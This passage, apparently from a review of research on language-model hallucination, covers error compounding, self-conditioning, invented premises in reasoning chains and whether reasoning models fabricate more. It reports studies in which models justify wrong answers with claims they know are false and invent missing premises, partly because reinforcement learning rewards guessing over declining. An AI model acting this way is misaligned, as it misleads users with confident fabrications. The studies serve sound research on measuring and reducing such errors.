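A combined rate can also be low because the model declines more often. Suppose it would give 49 false answers to 100 questions about obscure subjects in the low-resource language, but it declines to answer 20 of those 49. Its rate falls to 29%, below the 30% for obscure subjects in English, even though it knows no more than before. Researchers need to report abstentions for each combination to show whether a low rate comes from caution or knowledge.

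Two factors may also cause fabrication in the same way. An obscure subject and a low-resource language can both mean that a fact appeared only rarely in the training text. If the fact is already absent because the subject is obscure, asking in a low-resource language can't reduce the model's exposure to it any further. The combined effect could then be smaller than either prediction, even if the model doesn't abstain more often.

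### Studies that vary two factors

Badhe and colleagues write that linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal rarity often interact, but their survey doesn't measure by how much. Linardon and colleagues' six reviews allow a rough calculation, because they vary both the familiarity of the disorder and the specialisation of the review. In the specialised review on binge eating, GPT-4o would have made up 23% of the references if the increases from the two factors added, or 40% if the odds multiplied. The measured rate was 46%. For body dysmorphic disorder, the predictions are 38% and 62%, but the measured rate was 24%.

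These comparisons are very fragile. Both predictions depend on the general review of depression, which contained only one invented reference. If it had contained two, the odds-based prediction for binge eating would have been 25% instead of 40%. GPT-4o also wrote only one review per prompt, and references in the same review aren't independent. Linardon and colleagues did not model the interaction because the groups were too small.

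The package tests by Djire and colleagues contain far more data. They include a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, so they can show whether a small model and a less common programming language worsen each other's effects. The table gives the percentage of named packages that did not exist. The two predictions are calculated from the first three columns of rates.

| Family | Larger model, Python | Smaller model, Python | Larger model, Rust | If increases add | If odds multiply | Smaller model, Rust (measured) |
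|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12.1 | 24.1 | 18.5 | 30.5 | 34.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 21.2 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 12.6 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 49.1 |

For Gemma and Qwen, the measured rate is higher than both predictions, so the two factors reinforced each other even on the odds scale. For DeepSeek-Coder, it is far lower than both. The larger DeepSeek model was wrong about almost as many Rust packages as the smaller one, so smaller size added few errors. Each family shows the same pattern with Ruby in place of Rust. Whether small size and an uncommon language reinforce each other therefore depends on the model family, and three families are too few to say which outcome is typical.

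The smaller Qwen model also named nearly three times as many Rust packages per prompt as the larger one, and longer lists may include more guesses. List length doesn't explain the whole excess, because the excess remains when each prompt counts equally, however many packages the model names.

For human languages, the experiment by Oji and colleagues comes closest to testing the combined effect of language and rarity. When they switched from English to Persian, their model lost a larger share of its facts about rare subjects than about common ones, which suggests that the two factors reinforce each other in making a model lose access to facts. But the multiple-choice test didn't let the model decline to answer, so it doesn't show whether people who ask about obscure subjects in a smaller language receive more fabrications or more refusals.

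## How errors build up over many steps

A model may have learned every fact and rule a question requires and still answer wrongly, because it can make an error at each step. The chance of a wrong result grows as a chain gains more steps that can fail, an effect called error compounding. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the best-known conclusion from it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, where he said that autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, are doomed.

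If each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is

$$(1-e)^n$$

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

LeCun treats each token as a step and defines *e* as the chance that a token leaves the set of correct answers, according to a post of his copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't remove the problem, and that solving it would require models to stop writing token by token. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

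The same formula also gives some reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the values in the last column of the table grow very quickly once steps are reliable. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible chain ten times as long, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps.

### What the formula assumes

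The formula holds if every step has the same risk of error, errors are independent, nothing corrects a wrong step, and the result needs every step to be right. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and impossible to correct in the systems people use, especially those in which a separate checker guides the model.

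Testing the formula requires success rates at more than one length, because some value of *e* will fit any single rate. If a model gets 80% of its 500-token answers right, *e* is about 0.045%. The formula then predicts that the model will get only 11% of comparable 5,000-token answers right, which can be checked against its actual success rate at that length.

The assumption that every step carries the same risk matters most when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of a model's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk at every step. The average risk is 1% per step, but the model completes 57% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% it would complete if every step carried a 1% risk, because all the failures occur in the harder half.

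The formula doesn't require errors to be independent of one another. It requires only that the risk of a first error stays the same at each step while all earlier steps are correct. If one error permanently spoils the result, later errors don't change the outcome. When errors make further errors more likely, the text contains more false statements and recovery is harder, but the chance of finishing without any error is no lower.

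### When a model can recover

Dropping the assumption that nothing repairs an error changes the result completely. Suppose a correct chain goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a wrong one returns to a correct state with probability 0.1. If *a* is the share of chains that are correct now, the share after one more step is

$$a' = 0.99\,a + 0.1\,(1-a)$$

The share of correct chains stops changing when as many chains go wrong as recover at each step, which happens when 0.01*a* = 0.1(1 − *a*). That gives *a* = 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. The share settles at this level within 100 steps and is still there after 1,000, whereas the formula without repair gives 0.004% after 1,000 steps. Even with a repair chance of only 0.01, half of the chains would be correct in the long run.

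This is the share of chains that are correct at a given step. The share that have never contained an error still falls to 37% after 100 steps. Repair therefore helps a mathematical derivation, where only the final line counts, more than a biography, where a false sentence stays in the text unless the model later retracts it.

The model also treats every error as equally likely to be repaired. If one error in ten is instead permanent, about 84% of chains are correct after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The permanent errors make the share of correct chains keep falling as chains get longer, at roughly a tenth of the former rate.

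How often real models repair their errors is uncertain. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which reflection during reasoning mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it. Reflection that rarely changes answers could still repair a large share of errors. For example, if a model is right at first in 90 cases out of 100 and fixes 5 of the other 10, reflection changes only 5% of its answers but repairs half of its errors. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 312 papers and reports and rated the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as limited or mixed. They note that a longer chain gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them.

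### A few decisive steps

Another objection is that most tokens carry almost no risk. After "the United States of", nearly any model will write "America". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors gather at a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. They replace the single error rate with two:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

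Here *k* is the number of key tokens among *n*, and *e*_non approaches zero as the preceding text narrows down what can follow.

Concentrating the risk in a few steps does not by itself make a long answer more reliable. If 10 steps out of 100 each carry a 10% risk and the rest carry none, the chance of success is 35%, slightly worse than the 37% for an even risk of 1%. Concentration helps only if the number of risky steps, *k*, grows more slowly than the total number of steps, *n*. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, and that *k* may even stop growing, because a long argument can rest on a limited number of decisions. But they rely on a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context. If that share stayed fixed, *k* would grow in proportion to *n*, and the chance of success would still fall exponentially, though more slowly.

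Whether *k* levels off probably depends on the kind of text. A proof may need only three ideas however fully the model writes it out, while a biography adds new names and dates in every paragraph. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis and say that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates on the same test.

### Early tests

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues proved a version of the compounding result for long multiplication. To multiply by an *n*-digit number, a person writes one row for each digit, then shifts and adds the rows. The proof assumes that the model gets each row wrong with a fixed probability above zero and always adds the rows correctly. Wrong rows rarely cancel out when *n* is large, so the chance of a wrong product approaches 1 as *n* grows. Because the proof assumes a fixed error probability, it doesn't show whether a model that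 checks its rows would behave this way.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model commits to a false answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4, one on each of these topics: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer. On average, ChatGPT got 40% right and GPT-4 got 17%.

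The models then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new session it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models produced most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge. The exact percentages are less certain, because a model that tends to answer "no" would also reject false claims.

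The accuracy figures have a similar weakness because every question in a set had the same correct answer. A model that tended to call large numbers composite would fail nearly the whole set of primes, however good it was at arithmetic.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. These answers were longer, so a formula in which every extra token adds risk would have predicted more errors. Writing out the work before the verdict evidently removed more errors than the extra text introduced. But the models still built on their mistakes. In about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown that claim separately.

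### A long task with nothing to remember

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates carrying out steps from knowing facts and making plans. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies all the facts and the whole plan.

Most of the models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without a mistake by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. Qwen3 32B's result implies an average of about 95.5% per turn at most, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

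To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when the text it reads contains its own earlier errors. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record but also got worse when it contained errors.

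Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text treats its past answers as examples to follow, so after a run of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect, which fits this account. Telling it to check its earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in its context and contained mistakes.

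Earlier errors did not make the Qwen3 models more likely to make new ones when the researchers turned on their reasoning mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result rather than just a likely continuation. It may also help that the software deletes their reasoning after each turn, so they work out the next step afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough to remove the effect of earlier errors.

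Written reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model tested managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the compounding formula held, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

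The errors in this experiment were errors of execution, and no model had to recall a fact. Self-conditioning may still matter in more realistic work. The researchers read failed runs on three tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

### An invented fact inside a chain

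A calculation error and an invented premise can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different repairs. Yu and colleagues describe a model that gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1. The model made three more errors of this kind and used the results in later multiplications. Anyone who repeats the division will find the mistake, and the model may find it too. Reworking the steps will not reveal an invented premise, so someone has to check its source.

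Consider the question "Into which sea does the river flow that runs through the birthplace of the composer Ilse Marrandt?" Marrandt is imaginary, but suppose she was a minor composer born in Cologne. Cologne lies on the Rhine, so the answer is the North Sea. A model that has read her name a few times but never learned her birthplace might reason as follows:

1. Marrandt was born in Linz.
2. Linz lies on the Danube.
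3. The Danube flows into the Black Sea.

It then answers "the Black Sea". The answer is wrong because the birthplace in the first statement is invented, even though the other two statements are true and the logic is valid. A reader who checks the geography will find no error.

The model's confidence at the final step also doesn't reveal that an earlier step was a guess. The model may have spread its probability over a dozen towns when it wrote "Linz", but it can be almost certain where the Danube ends. Its confidence in "the Black Sea" therefore reflects its knowledge of rivers, not of Marrandt. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured a similar effect in long answers from Qwen3 models. The models' uncertainty jumped at the first false claim, then fell by half within a single token.

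Suppose the model has a 20% chance of knowing Marrandt's birthplace and a 95% chance of getting each of the other two steps right. It then has an 18% chance of getting all three right (0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95). For a famous composer, with a 95% chance at every step, it has an 86% chance. Adding two more easy steps to the question about Marrandt lowers the chance only from 18% to 16%. The number of obscure facts in a chain can matter much more than the number of steps.

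The final answer can also be right by luck. If Marrandt had been born in Vienna, which is also on the Danube, "the Black Sea" would be correct despite the invented birthplace. Grading only final answers would then leave the fabrication undetected.

Taking the most common of several answers works well against slips, which tend to vary between attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 points from such voting on a test of school mathematics, but add that it fails when the model lacks the fact. For Marrandt, the answers might name many different towns or agree on a false one, as they often did when Huang and colleagues resampled answers that were confident but wrong. The remedy is for the model to decline to answer when it reaches the birthplace, before it starts the easy steps.

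GPT-4 invented a link of this kind when Zhang and colleagues asked it about senators. It named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, but in a new session it correctly said that he had attended Bowdoin. Unlike the model in the Marrandt example, it could retrieve the right fact. Yu and colleagues also cite a study of graph colouring, a type of logic puzzle, in which models invented connections between points and then reasoned coherently from the wrong graph.

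Such examples don't show how often invented premises cause wrong answers. In one study that Yu and colleagues review, answers were less accurate when the reasoning contained a wrong fact, but harder questions could have caused both the wrong facts and the wrong answers. A stronger test would insert a false premise into some chains and a true one into others, chosen at random, and count how often the model reused or corrected each. It is also unclear how often invented references that return in later turns of a conversation cause further errors.

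### Why long answers contain more false claims

Claims in a long answer can become less reliable towards the end, even when they seldom depend on earlier ones, as with paragraphs about a person's schooling and marriage. An early error might spread, the growing text might interfere with the model's output, or the model might already have used the facts it reproduces most reliably.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested all three explanations on GPT-4o. The researchers asked the model for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked each claim automatically against Wikipedia and then Google. The checker agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 786 claims. The share of supported claims in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, it fell from 98.1%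 to 96.9%.

These drops are small, but the number of false claims grows much faster. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one, mostly because it makes five times as many claims.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether errors spread by changing details in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth (from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943), and letting GPT-4o continue.

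| Part of the biography | Supported, original start | Supported, altered start |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed, but a wrong birthday hardly constrains the rest of a biography. If the first sentence had called Ford a surgeon, the model might have invented a hospital and a medical degree to match. The test therefore doesn't rule out that more consequential errors lead to further ones.

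In one test, GPT-4o's later claims were about as well supported after a long passage as after a short one. The model wrote a section on a person's early life, then 200 words on their career. When the first section grew from about 100 to 400 words, the share of supported claims about the career fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

The researchers then kept the total length at 400 words and varied the number of topics. When GPT-4o wrote about early life or career alone, 86.0% of its claims were supported, compared with 88.3% when it covered both. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains, of up to 2.9 points. This fits the idea that a model states its most certain facts first and less certain ones later, as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to do when Giordano and Razniewski suggested longer lists of facts. If so, a request for 500 words should be riskier for an obscure person, because the model may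 have only a few reliable facts about them.

Chakrabarti disputes that running out of facts is the main cause. In Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion weights. After a supported claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Those factors imply rates of about 80% and 50% after a false claim, increases of roughly 6 and 21 percentage points.

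For a sequence of true and false claims, that gap is roughly the correlation between neighbours, so the Qwen3 results imply a correlation of 0.06 to 0.21. Zhao and colleagues found about 0.1 for GPT-4o and called it weak and short-lived. The two studies disagree more about the effect's importance than its size. Neighbouring errors can also share a cause. Two claims about the same little-known episode may both be false because the model has no information about it, even if neither claim influenced the other.

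Chakrabarti also concludes that larger models are less reliable, because their rate of false claims rises more steeply between the start and the end of an answer. The table shows the results for 401 open-ended topics. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | Rise in points | False at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 9 | 72% |
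| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 19 | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 23 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 20 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 15 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 17 | 28% |

The relative rise in false claims grows with model size largely because larger models start from a lower rate. In percentage points, the rise peaks at 4 billion weights, and the largest model makes the fewest false claims at both the start and the end of the answer. Its later claims deserve much less trust than its first ones, but calling it the least reliable model is misleading. A model that had run out of reliable facts would show the same decline in accuracy.

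The best evidence that errors spread comes from an experiment by Chakrabarti that intervened after a model's first false claim. The intervention compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model and made tokens less likely where the disagreement between the two was unusual, while keeping their average disagreement the same. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. However, these figures are for the best setting tried on each model, and the stronger model may have steered the weaker one away from falsehoods that only the stronger model could detect. Another language model judged the claims by searching the web, and no human checked its verdicts. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off.

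## Whether reasoning models fabricate more

Reasoning models differ from ordinary chatbots in three ways that could each affect how often they fabricate. They write a longer chain of text before answering, and their final answers tend to be more detailed. They have also had extra training, usually reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A comparison between the two kinds of model combines the effects of all three differences, and some may increase fabrication while others reduce it.

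Researchers can partly separate the effects of the reasoning chain, the reasoning training and the length of the answer. Hybrid models let users switch the reasoning chain on or off without changing the weights, so a difference between the two modes doesn't come from different stored knowledge. Researchers can study the effect of the training by testing a model before and after it. They can keep the length of the final answer roughly constant by asking questions with one-word answers.

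### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

Much of the debate goes back to April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, neither of which is still in production. The card compared them with an older reasoning model, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming the models declined every question they got neither right nor wrong.

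| Test | Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 80% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 got more questions right than o1 but also gave twice as many false answers. Both numbers could rise because o3 declined only about 8% of the questions, compared with 37% for o1. OpenAI similarly said that o3 makes more claims overall, but added that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's results to the model's smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world.

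The table can't show that reasoning causes fabrication, because o1 is also a reasoning model and the table includes no non-reasoning model for comparison. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines. On SimpleQA, o3's rate was only 7 percentage points higher than o1's.

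### Long answers and short ones

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on six tests requiring long answers. On average, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than Qwen-2.5-32B's. Newer models have replaced all four. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy, but the models in each pair differ in their reasoning chains and final answers as well as their training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of training.

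The ranking of the same two DeepSeek models reverses on short questions, with R1 doing better than V3. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and V3 23.8%. On TriviaQA, an easier test, R1 scored 79.0% and V3 76.8%.

Both results can be true, because a long answer gives the model room to add details it is less sure of. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish abstentions from false answers. If V3 had declined 10% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 none, R1 would have answered 72% falsely and V3 66%, even though R1 got more right.

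### A reward for answering and none for declining

Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically gives a model one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues made the same argument about how tests are scored, but a training reward affects the model more directly because it changes the weights. The training problems also come mostly from competitions and textbooks, where every problem has a solution, so the model gets little practice in recognising one that doesn't.

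Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the models declined unanswerable questions before and after training on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

All four models declined fewer questions after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from declining 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems to declining 8%. Comparing each model with its own earlier version gives better evidence that the training caused the change than comparing two finished products would.

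The researchers made problems unanswerable by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove essential information or make it vague. One problem describes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and asks which number someone erased, given the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out where the list starts. A model with the standard training made up the premise that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

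As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart and has a chance *p* of solving an answerable problem, declining earns 0.1 points on average and guessing earns 0.9*p*, so declining is better whenever *p* is below about 11%. A model that can recognise unanswerable problems has no reason to decline the others. Training on the mixture can therefore teach a model either to recognise unanswerable problems or to be more cautious in general, and the results are consistent with some of both.

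After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from faulty examples, since a manual check found that only 87% of the problems o3-mini had altered were unanswerable.

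Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But the only answerable questions they tested were in mathematics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have done just as well.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same loss of caution in a wider survey, which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and similar faults. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it is meant to improve, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal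 signals of whether a problem can be solved but fail to decline when it can't. If so, the training has weakened the link between those signals and the answer, much as a familiar name suppresses a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Reasoning doesn't always make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented and little-known items, and GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without, especially when the item was real but little known. DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning. The developer's choice of training seems to determine whether a model uses its reasoning to recognize that it has no answer or to produce one anyway.

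### Complete and partial training

Yao and colleagues argue that the effect depends on which stages of training a model goes through. They distinguish three routes to a reasoning model:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates long worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning
- reinforcement learning alone
- supervised fine-tuning alone, usually on chains written by a stronger model

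They compared 12 reasoning models with related models that don't reason. The table gives the average change in accuracy for each route, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Models | Change on SimpleQA, in points | Change on TriviaQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −2.1 | −18.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −2.6 | −4.0 |

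All four models with the complete training improved on both tests. On SimpleQA, most of the average gain comes from DeepSeek-R1, and the other three models gained a point or less. The gains on TriviaQA, which has almost 18,000 questions, are too large to be due to chance.

Some of the models that did worse may have failed without fabricating anything, since a reasoning chain that never reaches an answer lowers accuracy just as an invented answer does. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues found that such models tend to get stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning or give a final answer that doesn't match their reasoning.

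They also found that the probabilities of models with partial training matched their accuracy poorly. These models' internal activity contained less information about whether an answer was right, while that of models with complete training contained more. This bears more directly on fabrication, because a model that can't distinguish recall from guesswork has no basis for declining to answer.

The models differ in more than their training stages, though. DeepSeek-R1 is a large company's flagship product, while several of the others are small models or research prototypes. Qwen3-32B is a hybrid model that the researchers tested with reasoning on and off, so its improvement came from the reasoning chain rather than different training. A better-controlled experiment would train one base model by each of the three routes.

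Researchers still disagree about whether training that combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning increases hallucination. In their survey, Hu and colleagues contrast Yao's results with those of Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

### One model with reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps models answer questions such as when someone was born, even though there is nothing to work out, and investigated why. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all since superseded, on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates.

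The researchers drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* answers was right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both tests, and the gain often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, the chance nearly doubled in some cases. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so the gain seems to come from better recall.

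With many attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. If it guessed at random among 50 possible years, it would have an 87% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 100 attempts. The EntityQuestions items have many possible answers, which limits such luck. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of single answers.

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that a chain gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the chain contains. To test this, they replaced each chain with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table shows single-answer accuracy. The last three rows come from a separate analysis, so small differences between them and the first two may not be meaningful.

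| Chain before the answer | SimpleQA (corrected) | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| filler of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| reasoning that recalls facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| reasoning that recalls only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler alone produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The model did worse when the filler sentence appeared only once than when the filler ran to full length, so the reasoning mode itself doesn't explain the whole effect. In one case, the model said Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but it gave the correct year, 2018, with either ordinary reasoning or long filler.

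On SimpleQA, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined from about 4,000 onwards. Since filler contains no false statements that could mislead the model, the decline shows that length can worsen results without errors accumulating.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model find the right one. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from reasoning like this, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with its reasoning turned off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When the model is allowed many attempts, the facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning.

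*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which shares two authors with that paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that frontier models need reasoning to recall 10–20% of facts, and that reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, four reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can. Their recall improves when they are told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics.

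Reasoning also makes some answers worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 models question by question on TriviaQA.

| Qwen3 model | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% |
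| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Reasoning gave the 8B model a net gain of about 4 points, but the model missed 14% of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning. Its reasoning chains for those questions often contained phrases such as "But wait" or "Hmm, not sure", so it may have reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Some of the changes in both directions may be random, because a model can give different answers in two runs of the same mode. Comparing two runs without reasoning would show how many answers change by chance.

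These studies measure how often a model reaches the right answer. A model that answers more questions correctly with reasoning could still give more false answers if it also declines fewer questions, as o3 did on PersonQA.

### When an invented fact enters the chain

If recalled facts help a model find an answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every extracted fact in 100 chains per question. They called a chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

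| Test | Right after a clean chain | Right after a hallucinated chain |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (corrected) | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which probably explains much of this gap. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate after hallucinated chains against the rate after clean ones and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

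This is evidence that false facts do harm, but much less than the raw percentages suggest, and even the slopes may overstate the effect. Some questions had only ten chains of one kind, so their success rates are imprecise, and imprecision in the rate for clean chains flattens a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. The average difference between the two rates would be a better measure. The comparison is also not randomised.

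A user might gain some accuracy by avoiding such chains. Keeping only chains whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3% (last row of the earlier table). Gekhman and colleagues only simulated this selection, and in practice it would need a fact checker. If the model could use web search to check facts, it could often look up the answer directly.

### The HalluHard benchmark

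HalluHard tests long answers in conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model asks follow-up questions, so that each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, except on the programming questions.

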